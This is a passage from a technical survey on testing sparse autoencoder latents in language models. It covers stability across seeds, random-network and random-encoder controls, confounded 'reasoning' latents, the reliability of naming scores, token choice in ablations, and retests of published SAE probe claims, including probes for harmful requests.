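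This is only mild reassurance about a selected latent. The subspace of unstable latents in GPT-2 has an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, and even a random 450-dimensional subspace contains 59% of any direction's squared length on average. We therefore learn little about a latent from knowing that it lies in such a subspace. The overlap between two short lists of selected latents is a much more informative test.

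Another option is to build a dictionary from latents that recur across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several seeds, removed duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary and was slightly better at predicting concepts from a single latent (0.673 against 0.656).

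### Does stability go with interpretability?

If stable latents were also the meaningful ones, retraining would be an easy way to decide which latents deserve attention. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this in Boltz-1, an open-source model that predicts the structure of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which are roughly analogous to tokens in a text. They had three dictionaries of 2,048 latents, and measured a latent's stability as its average cosine similarity with its matches in the other two.

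To measure a latent's interpretability, they showed a language model five stretches of protein and asked it to pick the one on which the latent didn't fire. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and a latent passed if the model was right at least half the time.

The link between stability and interpretability depended on which latents they compared. They first compared the most and least stable latents, matched on firing frequency, and found no difference, but the matching had put both groups among frequently firing latents, almost none of which were interpretable. A broader sample showed a correlation, partly because latents that detect a single amino acid are both stable and easy to recognise. Finally, they sampled from the 20th to the 60th percentile of firing frequency, where an analysis with known protein annotations had shown the strongest link. Of the 141 latents in this sample,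 nine of the 17 stable ones passed, compared with eight of the other 124.

Jedryszek and Crook disclose this history in an appendix and warn that they chose the final range knowing where stability helped. The last result is still too strong to dismiss as luck (p = 0.000008), even after correcting for three attempts. They also found a link overall in their annotation analysis of 12,204 latents across 21 layers, but not among the 20% of latents that fired most often. The link is probably real for rarer latents, but reporting only one of the three comparisons would have been misleading.

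Mixing different kinds of latent had a similar effect elsewhere in the study. For each known concept and layer, Jedryszek and Crook picked the latent that detected the concept best, a rule much like those used to select latents for text. The correlation between stability and detection quality was 0.51 across all 735 selected latents, but only 0.09 to 0.19 within each type of concept.

These winners also give a rare estimate of how often latents selected with labels recur across dictionaries. By the strict rule, 56% of the winners for amino acids had a match in both other dictionaries, but only 15% of the winners for annotated functions did. Match rates may well be higher in sparser dictionaries, since these allow 256 active latents for activations with 384 entries, which is even denser than the least stable Pythia setting.

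A much simpler measure, the share of a latent's firings that fall on its most common amino acid, was a better guide than stability to which latents would pass. It also needs no second dictionary. Of the 17 latents it ranked highest, 12 passed, compared with nine for stability. Jedryszek and Crook thought of this measure after seeing the results on the same latents, so the comparison needs repeating on new ones. The language model's verdicts also seem to have depended mainly on which amino acids were highlighted, which favours this measure.

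Discarding unstable latents would have been a mistake here. One latent fired on nine of the 23 copies of a short motif found in kinases, a family of enzymes, and fired 114 times as often on the motif's histidine as on histidines in general. Four others fired at sites that bind zinc. All five had a stability below 0.5, and Jedryszek and Crook found no shared subspace for them either. Their subspace overlap was 0.13, compared with 0.36 for latents that detect single amino acids. A latent that doesn't recur can still be strongly associated with something real, but it can't support the claim that every dictionary would find it.

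### Dictionaries with random parts

A researcher can test whether training the dictionary was useful by comparing the selected latent with the best one from a dictionary whose directions are partly random. Retraining cannot show this. Korznikov and colleagues made the comparison with three controls. The first fixes the decoder at random values and trains the encoder. The second fixes the encoder and trains the decoder and the thresholds at which latents fire. The third trains the decoder but keeps each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

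Their figures of 0.69 for a random dictionary and 0.72 for a trained one are the accuracies of a classifier that uses only the best latent, where guessing gives 0.50. Both come from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and three seeds per dictionary. At layer 19, the same random control scored 0.73 and the trained dictionary 0.81. Across two layers of Gemma, one layer of Llama 3 8B and two types of SAE, the trained dictionary was significantly better than the control in 21 of 30 comparisons, though one of those 21 controls had failed to learn anything. In five of the six combinations of layer and SAE type, at least one control was not significantly worse than the trained dictionary, but three seeds give these tests little power.

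The 0.69 also comes from a control in which Korznikov and colleagues randomized the decoder but trained the encoder as usual. A classifier uses only the latents' activations, which come from the encoder, so the control with a random encoder is more relevant for a latent selected by its activations. That control scored 0.64 in the same setting, and trained dictionaries were significantly better in 11 of 12 comparisons with random encoders.

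The control with limited movement is also less random than it seems, because its latents can still learn a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues argue that these latents are too close to random directions to line up with real features, but a unit direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to that starting direction.

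Even so, a random encoder does far better than guessing. Suppose some direction in activation space separates positive from negative reviews. If activations varied equally in all 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random directions would correlate with it at about 0.09. If nearly all the variation lay in 50 dimensions, the correlation would be about 0.58. The association would then be real, and would hold up on new reviews and after any correction for multiple tests, but it would not depend on anything the dictionary had learned.

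### Networks with random weights

A more drastic control replaces the language model itself with an untrained copy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts a well-known precedent from brain imaging. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond, because it tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests.

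*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with BERT, an early language model from Google, after replacing all its weights with random values. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with sentiment, with p-values below 0.05. The paper calls this the easy case because these weak correlations, like those in the salmon's voxels, would not be expected to remain significant after a correction for multiple tests.

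In a harder case, the researchers trained probes for sentiment on 1,000 sentences, using each layer of the real BERT and of 100 randomly reinitialised copies. Every layer of the real model clearly beat guessing, and would still have done so after a correction for the number of layers. But no layer was significantly better than the random copies. At the usual 5% level, this means that at each layer, at least five of the 100 copies matched or beat the trained model.

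A probe can predict sentiment from a random network's activations because they still depend on the input words. An untrained network gives "awful" and "brilliant" different activations, and averaging over a sentence keeps a rough record of which words it contained. The probe can then learn from the labels which words go with which class. The correlation between the activations and sentiment is real, so a multiple-testing correction should not remove it, but the correlation does not show that the network has learned about sentiment.

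BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite this result. Its later layers outperformed the random networks by a wider margin, and a larger experiment might find a significant difference. When the researchers probed for parts of speech instead, the middle layers did beat the random networks, though by much less than they beat a simple baseline.

Similarly, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that SAEs trained on randomly initialised language models still produce latents with plausible automatic descriptions. Gerasimov and colleagues also obtained high description scores from a random GPT-2. But retraining the dictionaries with new seeds did distinguish the random network from the trained one, because few of the random network's latents were stable, while the trained network kept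 a large stable set.

### Choosing a control

| Control | What the researcher replaces | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The link between texts and labels | The latent is associated with the label |
| New seeds | The starting weights of the dictionary | The latent, or its subspace, does not depend on one training run |
| Random encoder | The directions that decide when latents fire | Training the dictionary helped to find the latent |
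| Random network | The weights of the language model | What the latent detects depends on what the model learned |

With a random encoder or network, the researcher has to repeat the entire search. If the original latent was the best of 16,384, its score should compete with the best of 16,384 from each control, not with a typical random latent. For $B$ random controls, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the p-value

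$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{controls that score at least as high}\}}{B+1}.$$

Repeating the selection takes at least 19 controls to reach a p-value of 0.05. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries took about 12 hours to train on one high-end graphics processor, so 19 would take about 228 hours. If the controls are random networks, the researcher also has to train a new dictionary on each randomised copy. Simple probes take much less compute, and the paper suggests reinitialising only part of the network, such as a single block of layers.

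A random network can also expose some confounds. Kantamneni and colleagues found a punctuation latent that separated AI-written from human text. It would probably turn up again with new seeds, since punctuation is frequent and easy to represent. But an untrained network also gives full stops their own activations, so a dictionary trained on such a network would probably contain a latent that scores about as well. That would be good reason to suspect that the original latent was detecting a surface feature of the text.

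## Testing what a selected feature detects and whether the model uses it

A latent can detect something other than the concept it is named after, even if it passes a held-out test, survives resampling and reappears in a retrained dictionary. Ma and colleagues tested for this in latents that seem to detect reasoning.

### What the reasoning latents responded to

Ma and colleagues compared ordinary web text with two collections of step-by-step reasoning. s1K contains hard mathematics problems with worked solutions, and General Inquiry contains questions on many subjects. They took 1,000 texts from each source. A latent qualified as a candidate if it had a Cohen's $d$ of at least 0.3, an AUC of at least 0.6 and a Bonferroni-corrected p-value of at most 0.01. They kept the 100 candidates with the highest $d$ in each of 14 main settings, which covered three models, several layers and both collections.

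For each candidate latent, they found the tokens and short phrases on which it fired most strongly in the reasoning texts. They then inserted a few of these, for example three single tokens, into ordinary 64-token texts and measured how much the latent's activation rose. They tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting the tokens at the start or replacing random words, and classified each latent by its largest response across the eight.

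| Model | Mean $d$ between reasoning and web text | Latents with a large response ($d \ge 0.8$) | Latents with any response ($d \ge 0.2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.78 to 1.00 | 23% to 54% | 45% to 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.89 to 1.04 | 39% to 66% | 72% to 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.68 and 0.78 | 46% and 25% | 77% and 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 and 1.02 | 37% and 26% | 83% and 67% |
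| Gemma 2 9B | 0.71 and 0.76 | 8% and 6% | 46% and 43% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.64 and 0.60 | 2% and 1% | 56% and 43% |

The first three rows show the main settings, where a few tokens triggered 45% to 90% of the selected latents. Hardly any latents in the Gemma 2 models responded strongly, so dependence on single tokens varies a lot between models.

In the main settings, 364 of the 1,400 latents did not clearly respond to the inserted tokens. For 248 of them, Ma and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write counterexamples. Gemini read texts on which the latent fired, guessed what pattern the latent detected, and wrote two kinds of test. The first was text that had the pattern but involved no reasoning, which counted as a false positive if the latent reached half its highest activation on the reasoning examples. The second was a paraphrase that kept the reasoning but dropped the pattern, which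 counted as a false negative if the latent stayed below 5% of that highest activation. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each.

None of the 248 latents met the criteria for a reasoning feature, and 236 of Gemini's verdicts were high-confidence. None of the 117 latents tested in the other three models met them either.

One latent in Gemma 3 4B, for instance, fired on a worked subtraction problem about stickers, but it was actually responding to first-person planning with words like "effectively" and "thoroughly". It also fired on an account of somebody stocking a break room with coffee, written in the same style, and hardly responded to a paraphrase of the sticker solution in plain sentences.

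### Noise and confounds

Selection noise cannot explain the high $d$ values of these latents. With 1,000 texts per corpus, the best of 16,384 unrelated latents typically reaches a $d$ of about 0.18, while the selected latents averaged 0.68 to 1.04 in the main settings. If new texts came from the same collections, even a latent with a true $d$ of 0.3 would pass a held-out test of the same size more than 99% of the time, after correction for 100 latents.

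The latents' association with the reasoning texts is therefore real but confounded. The latents respond to planning phrases, formal explanation and mathematical notation, which are much more common in those texts than in web text. The two failures behave differently when the data change.

| New data | Latent selected by chance | Latent that tracks a confound |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out texts from the same sources | The association disappears | The association remains |
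| A hundred times as many texts from the same sources | The best chance score falls from 0.18 to about 0.02 | The score stays about the same |
| Texts that separate the concept from the cue | No association | The latent follows the cue |

Comparing the top latents from a second collection can hint at a confound before anyone writes counterexamples. A latent that tracked reasoning in general should usually appear on both lists, but in the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 latents for s1K and the top 100 for General Inquiry shared only 11 to 32. That is still more than chance would produce, since two random lists would share fewer than one on average. A latent's absence from the second list isn't conclusive, because a latent ranked 101st may still score well there.

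Both failures can occur in one study. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) compared 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions that a language model had written during reinforcement learning. They trained a dictionary on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for these texts and used the silhouette score to measure how well the latents separated the two groups. This score is near 0 when groups overlap completely and near 1 when they form tight, distant clusters. It was 0.005 with all 16,384 latents, and 0.79 after they kept only the latents that individually separated the groups and plotted the texts on a low-dimensional map.

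Nagilla and colleagues point out that the selection step produced this jump, because they chose latents that separated these texts and then measured the separation on the same texts. When they repeated this with the 50 most different latents from a general-purpose dictionary, the score was only 0.02.

They also found that a boxed final answer was a confound, since it appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones. A classifier using only word and phrase frequencies, not activations, reached an AUC of 0.75 on held-out texts. Length, a boxed answer and a properly closed reasoning block were enough for an AUC of 0.70.

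Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the latents mostly detect whether a solution is complete, which may be too specific. The figure of 0.70 has a margin of ±0.20, and removing the answer-format words barely changed the text classifier's cross-validated AUC (0.83 instead of 0.84), so other differences in wording must matter too. But if word counts separate the groups this well, the separation is not evidence that the latents track the quality of reasoning. The same simple baseline would be worth running for almost any selected latent.

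### How far the reasoning result goes

Ma and colleagues classified each latent by the strongest of eight responses. This is a form of selection, but the resulting inflation is small. With 500 texts before and 500 after the insertion, the standard error of $d$ is about 0.063, so a $d$ of 0.2 is more than three standard errors from zero. An unaffected latent would reach 0.2 in at least one of eight attempts less than 1% of the time.

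A more serious problem is that a $d$ of 0.2 is a weak response. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would lower the range from 45%–90% to 29%–75%. Ma and colleagues also report raw activations for Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, the setting with the fewest responsive latents. Inserting tokens closed 94% of the gap in mean activation between web text and reasoning text, but only 36% of the gap in median activation. A few very active latents probably account for much of the 94%.

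A latent would also be expected to fire on the tokens most strongly associated with it, and many latents unrelated to reasoning would do the same. Comparing the selected latents with randomly chosen ones would show whether selecting for reasoning favours token detectors or whether most latents in these dictionaries are token detectors anyway.

The definition of a reasoning feature is strict, and some of the counterexamples are debatable. In one false positive, tourists who want to reach a temple must first cross the jungle and then a river, which is arguably simple practical reasoning. One false negative paraphrases a passage in which the writer works out which AI trends matter. The paraphrase states plainly that generative AI is advancing quickly, which keeps the conclusion but drops most of the thinking. The same language model also guessed the pattern, wrote the counterexamples and gave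 the verdict. A result of zero out of 248 would be easier to interpret alongside a positive control, such as a latent for French text that passed the same procedure.

Still, the strict definition is appropriate for a strong claim. Someone who reports "the model's reasoning feature" is claiming that the latent follows reasoning even when the style changes, and the sticker example is a fair test of that. These counterexamples don't count against the weaker claim that a latent helps to distinguish s1K from web text.

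Reasoning may also be spread over many latents, in which case testing them one at a time would miss it. Ma and colleagues accept this possibility, and they offer a simple model of why dictionaries might favour cues. They write the activation on a reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is a random vector that varies with how the text expresses its reasoning. This vector is spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions and has an average squared length of 1. An L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$ shrinks each coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets any smaller coordinate to zero. The cue occupies one coordinate of size $a$, but each of the others has a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$.

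With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the cue keeps 56% of its squared length. The rest keeps 42% if it is spread over four directions, but only 0.24% if it is spread over 100. A similar result provably holds for dictionaries that keep a fixed number of active latents. However, the model assumes that reasoning texts share no direction except the cue. If they did share another, a dictionary could keep it as easily as the cue.

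Some evidence suggests that single tokens are the wrong scale for studying reasoning. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) trained classifiers to predict properties of a whole reasoning step from ordinary token-level latents. For most properties, the classifiers did about as well as naive baselines, even when a second network combined the latents from every token in the step. A dictionary trained on whole steps predicted a step's length and first token almost perfectly. Because these are surface properties, the result shows a mismatch of scale between tokens and steps rather than a better detector of reasoning.

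A researcher who thinks reasoning is spread over many latents can test this by training a classifier on all 100 selected latents and running it on the same counterexamples. If its predictions also track the planning phrases, using more latents hasn't solved the problem.

### Choosing a name

Naming a latent involves another selection, because the language model that writes the name usually works from the texts on which the latent fires most strongly. Suppose a latent fires on 900 food reviews, with activations around 5, and on 100 enthusiastic film reviews, with activations around 8, and the standard deviation is 1 in both groups. The ten highest activations will almost certainly all come from the film reviews. The model will name the latent "praise", although 90% of the texts on which it fires are about food.

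*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) described a version of this problem before SAEs became common. Single neurons in BERT, and combinations of neurons, seemed to represent one simple concept but actually represented something far more complex. The examples that activated a neuron most strongly could suggest one clear pattern in one dataset and an unrelated pattern in another. The paper attributes the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to common datasets covering only a narrow slice of possible sentences.

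A name is therefore a hypothesis, and testing it requires texts that were not given to the naming model, including some on which the latent fires weakly. Most studies score names automatically. In simulation, a language model uses the name to predict the latent's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. In detection, the model uses the name to sort texts by whether they activate the latent.

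van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how stable such scores are. They scored up to about 270 latents under varying conditions in two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. For each condition they calculated a reliability coefficient, the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. A value of 1 means that every repetition gives the same scores, and a value near 0 means that a latent's score on one run says nothing about its score on the next. The table gives Pythia first and Apertus second.

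| What changed between runs | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Which example texts were drawn | −0.02 and −0.05 | 0.18 and 0.07 |
| The corpus | 0.03 and 0.16 | 0.15 and 0.41 |
| The model that wrote the name | 0.57 and 0.44 | 0.75 and 0.85 |
| The wording of the name | 0.86 and 0.93 | 0.82 and 0.93 |

Drawing new examples from the same corpus almost completely reshuffled the latents' scores. At a reliability of 0.18, a latent that scores two standard deviations above average on one draw will score about 0.36 standard deviations above average on the next. This is the winner's curse again, and it affects anyone who picks the best-named latents to show in a paper. For both scores, the top ten latents on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as chance would predict. Averaging over ten draws would raise a reliability of 0.18 to about 0.69, but would do little for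 simulation scores, whose reliability was close to zero.

Changing the corpus is a less clear-cut test, since a latent may really be specific to one kind of text. But van der Ben and colleagues found the same instability between two collections of general web text. Average scores across all latents hardly changed in most conditions, so a paper that reports only averages would not reveal the problem. Comparing the names would not reveal it either, because they stayed similar even when their scores changed. The type of SAE mattered much less than these choices. In Pythia, it accounted for less than 7% of the variance in simulation scores, while the draw accounted for 59%. These results come from one scoring model and one layer of each language model.

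### High scores without reading the name

The way test examples are built can also reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored results from a test called fuzzing for 500 GPT-2 latents on Neuronpedia, a public website cataloguing latents and their names. In fuzzing, a language model is given a text with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the latent's name. Neuronpedia cuts its positive examples around the strongest activation, which falls on the middle token 91% of the time.

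A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without reading the name, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models, which did read the name. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to rebuild them from what was probably the right version of the code. If the marks on the negative examples were at random positions, the rule would score 0.880. Another rule, which only counts the marks and so doesn't depend on their positions, scored 0.969.

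Chen found related problems in Delphi, an open-source toolkit for naming latents, and in OpenAI's published data on GPT-2 XL neurons. Delphi reused a random seed for two steps, so the naming model had already been given 10 of the 50 test examples for every latent, a clear case of double dipping. OpenAI's data list each neuron's five most activating sequences first. Simply predicting activity on those five gave an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions.

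The language models may not have used the shortcut, since they rarely followed the middle-token rule in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Chen also used one commercial model to compute simulation scores for 49 latents on two sets of texts, Neuronpedia's stored snippets and natural text cut at random positions. The latents ranked fairly similarly on the two sets (a rank correlation of 0.73), but the average score was 0.478 on the snippets and 0.331 on the natural text. When Chen shuffled the names among the latents, the average on the natural text fell to 0.013.

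The names therefore carry information, but a fuzzing score such as 0.84 means little by itself. Chen recommends also reporting the score of the best rule that ignores the name. Shuffling the names is an even simpler control, and anyone with a scoring pipeline can run it.

### From detection to use

Even an accurate name for a latent would not show that the model uses it. In a small steering experiment, Ma and colleagues took the three top latents for s1K in Gemma 3 12B and added each one's direction at twice its highest activation. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The first two figures are below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. Adding many other directions at that strength might have the same effect, so the experiment provides little evidence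 about whether these latents take part in reasoning.

Suppressing latents raises a similar difficulty. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) suppressed the three latents with the highest total activation during step-by-step reasoning, and both the model's reasoning and its ability to produce formal output deteriorated. The paper concludes that the same latents carry both reasoning and formatting. But suppressing three very active latents could also damage the output generally, so a fair comparison would suppress other equally active latents. Ma and colleagues' tests do not rule out latents that mix reasoning and formatting.

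### Which token to ablate

The e-value tests described earlier can establish that an ablation effect is real, but the researcher still has to decide where to measure it, because a latent may fire on hundreds of tokens. Researchers usually choose the token where the latent fires most strongly. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that each dictionary's own activations then determine where it is tested.

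Noël removes latent $f$ at token $t$ and measures how much the model's prediction of the next token changes:

$$h_t' = h_t - a_f d_f, \qquad \text{effect} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid h_t)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid h_t')\big).$$

Here $a_f$ is the latent's activation, $d_f$ is its direction, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two predictions are identical.

Noël first compared six of Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, matching latents by direction. Depending on the pair of dictionaries, only 30% to 48% of the matched latents fired most strongly on the same token as their counterparts. Even among near-identical latents, the figure reached 60%.

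To find out how much this matters, Noël trained six small dictionaries from the same starting weights, changing one training choice each time, so that a latent with a given number meant roughly the same thing in all six. He did this for two real language models and calculated how much of the variance in ablation effects came from particular latents having different effects in different dictionaries.

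| Model | Each dictionary's own tokens | The same tokens for all |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 93 latents | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B, 53 latents | 11.9% | 2.4% |

Most of the apparent disagreement disappeared once Noël measured every dictionary at the same tokens. The second result depends partly on how Noël chose those tokens, since another reasonable rule gave 6.3% instead of 2.4%. The comparison also includes only latents that fire on a common token in all six dictionaries, and these dictionaries were trained on only 12 million tokens, far fewer than Google's.

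More text makes the problem worse. As the evaluation text grew sixteenfold, the share of Gemma 2 2B latents for which two dictionaries gave the same token fell from 18% to 10%, because there were more candidate tokens.

The choice of token matters within a single dictionary too. Noël attributes 67% of the variance to differences between tokens for the same latent in the same dictionary, and could not explain these differences by position in the text or activation strength. A single ablation result for the praise latent may therefore reflect the chosen token more than the latent. A better test would be to ablate the latent at a random sample of the tokens on which it fires and report the whole range of effects.

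The researcher should also report how large each intervention was, because removing a strongly active latent changes the activations more. In one of Noël's comparisons, rarely active latents in a trained dictionary had about 0.7 times the effect of those in a random control. After Noël divided each effect by the size of the intervention, the ratio was about 1.7.

### Latents that match a direction but never fire

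An ablation can also have no effect because there was nothing to remove. Bal's audit *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (July 2026) studied this mainly in a toy network that compresses 32 artificial features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained SAEs on the network's activations and matched each known feature to the latent with the highest absolute cosine similarity, counting 0.90 or above as a successful match.

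In a well-trained dictionary, all 22 features had a matching latent, but two of those latents never fired when their feature was present, despite cosines above 0.999. In a poorly tuned dictionary, this happened to three of 18 matches. The 77% highlighted in Bal's abstract comes from an earlier run. The abstract describes it as a share of the features that passed the 0.90 threshold, but it is 17 of all 22 pairs, and only one of those 17 had passed.

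The two failures in the good dictionary occurred because the toy model stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions, and the dictionary learned one latent for each pair. Since activations cannot be negative, the latent fires for only one feature in the pair, but a comparison that ignores the sign matches it to both. Ablating the latent therefore does nothing to the second feature, but steering with the sign reversed changed one such feature 310 times as much as it changed the others on average. A latent can therefore be useless for monitoring a feature but still work well for controlling it.

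Bal's only test on a real language model was small, covering 83 concepts in GPT-2 small with eight prompts that contained each concept and eight that did not. Only seven concepts had a latent with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those seven latents never fired on its concept (14%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 58%).

A researcher who starts with a direction, such as the weights of a probe, and looks up the nearest latent may choose one that never fires on texts containing the concept. Running the encoder on a few hundred such texts will reveal this before any ablation. The risk is lower when a classifier selects latents by their activations, because it cannot choose one that never fires on the labelled texts.

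## Which published feature claims have held up

Researchers have retested several well-known claims about SAE latents on new data, on other models or against stronger baselines. Some claims failed, and most of the others held up only in a narrower form.

### Probes built from latents

In 2024, Kantamneni and colleagues posted early results online that favoured probes built from SAE latents. They compared these probes with ordinary ones, trained directly on a model's activations, on about 60 text classification tasks. The SAE probes performed better in 27% of the comparisons, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training texts. They also seemed to be more robust to wrong labels. Kantamneni and colleagues recommended SAE probes as an additional tool for practitioners.

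Some of the wins were probably luck, because the researchers tried several dictionaries, kept the one that beat the ordinary probes most often on the test texts, and then counted wins on test texts too. A win rate of 27% also helps only someone who knows beforehand which tasks suit SAE probes. When the researchers later had to choose between methods without seeing the test scores, they could not reliably pick the better one.

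Their 2025 paper uses 113 datasets and reverses the conclusion. It relies on a rule that Kantamneni and colleagues call the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, the rule picks the method with the highest AUC on validation data and reports that method's AUC on test data. They apply it once to a set $B$ of ordinary methods and once to $B$ plus a set $S$ of SAE probes:

$$\hat m(M) = \arg\max_{m\in M}\text{AUC}_{\text{val}}(m), \qquad \text{gain} = \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(\hat m(B\cup S)\big)-\text{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(\hat m(B)\big).$$

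The gain is negative if an SAE probe scores best on the validation data and then does worse on the test data. Choosing by test score would hide such cases and inflate the other gains. For example, if six equally good SAE probes had test AUCs with independent errors of about 0.02, the best test AUC would exceed the true value by 0.025 on average.

The ordinary methods ranged from logistic regression to a small neural network. With up to 1,024 training texts, the rule chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. SAE probes also brought no average gain with as few as two training texts, or when one class made up as little as 5% of the data. The rule doesn't work when labels are wrong, because the validation labels are wrong too. For that case, the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression and again found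 no advantage.

They also tested probes on eight datasets where the test text differed from the training text, and SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression. One dataset was the one with the "living room" latent, whose AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.64 on French text. To check whether the SAE probe failed because it also relied on irrelevant latents, the researchers had a language model rank the probe's eight latents by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant one raised the AUC on this dataset by just 0.024, so the main problem was the relevant latent, which was less active on every translation they tried than on the English phrase.

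### A result from a single dataset

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to reproduce a result from Anthropic, whose researchers had reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes on one dataset. To make the comparison fair, the Anthropic team had max-pooled both the SAE latents and each entry of the raw activations. But a single entry usually has no meaning of its own, so max-pooling works poorly for an ordinary probe.

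A better way to pool activations is to let the probe learn which tokens matter:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t w_t\,(x_t\cdot v), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s\cdot q}},$$

where $x_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$. The learned vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ determines what the probe reads there.

| SAE probes | Ordinary probes | Datasets on which SAE probes won |
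|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either, chosen on validation data | Last token or learned weights, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

More than half of the large advantage that SAE probes seemed to gain from pooling disappeared once the ordinary probes could also use all the tokens. The rates fit 1, 9 and 4 wins on 46 datasets, fewer than the 60 the paper mentions. The exact rates are uncertain, since with 4 wins in 46 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 21%.

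The researchers did not have Anthropic's dataset, so they could not check the original result. That dataset may be one of the minority on which SAE probes do better. The broader claim that SAE probes are generally better did not hold up.

### Harmful requests in new disguises

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) expected SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar text, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less able to fit accidental patterns in its training data. They tested this in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, using probes that detect whether a user is asking a chat model for something harmful.

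The harmful requests in the training data came from HarmBench, a collection for testing model safeguards, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The researchers added jailbreaks, phrasings designed to get a model to comply with a harmful request. They also added harmless tasks that quote a harmful request, such as counting its words. The 3,850 examples used to test the probes on unfamiliar text came from other sources and used jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were not in the training data.

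An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar requests. The best single latent did worse on both. Probes with five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar requests but lost more accuracy on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the dictionaries further on chat text narrowed the gap but did not close it.

This failure can't be due to chance, since the latents worked on held-out requests of the familiar kind. They may have tracked something that usually accompanies harmful intent, or the dictionary may have lacked a latent for harmful intent itself. Ordinary probes also did slightly worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activations, so the dictionary had lost some relevant information.

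Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment does not measure the quality of a dictionary, because even a perfect dictionary might not produce short probes that generalise better than ordinary probes. A member of the team replied that the size of the gap still suggested the dictionaries had not found the right concepts. Marks's objection is a good reason not to conclude that the latents are meaningless, but the experiment still counts against the practical claim that a short list of latents would detect harmful intent more robustly.

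### Finding flaws in datasets

The same project also produced a success. When Smith and colleagues looked at the latents that best separated the two training sources, one of the best seemed to detect question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. The team then removed such formatting differences, which probably also helped the ordinary probe generalise. They doubt they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone.

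Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw through their punctuation latent, and Anthropic's researchers also reported that latents can expose accidental patterns in a dataset. This use of selected latents is among the better-supported claims about them, since three teams reported it on different data.

Kantamneni and colleagues studied CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent predicted the labels with an AUC of 0.76, and many of its apparent mistakes were sentences labelled grammatical that looked ungrammatical, such as "Our love their". Three language models then classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority answer differed from 25% of the original labels. On those sentences, the latent matched the majority answer more often than an ordinary probe did.

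That comparison is biased in the latent's favor. The original labels are by definition wrong on all of those sentences, so random guessing would score higher than a classifier that had learned the labels perfectly. Over all the sentences, the latent and the ordinary probe were about equally accurate, so if the latent was 12 points better on the disputed quarter, it must have been about 4 points worse on the rest.

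Ordinary probes could also have revealed both flaws. When the researchers ran the probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it was most active on punctuation. Latents made the flaws easier to find, partly because public websites already list descriptions for many of them.

### Removing gender from a classifier

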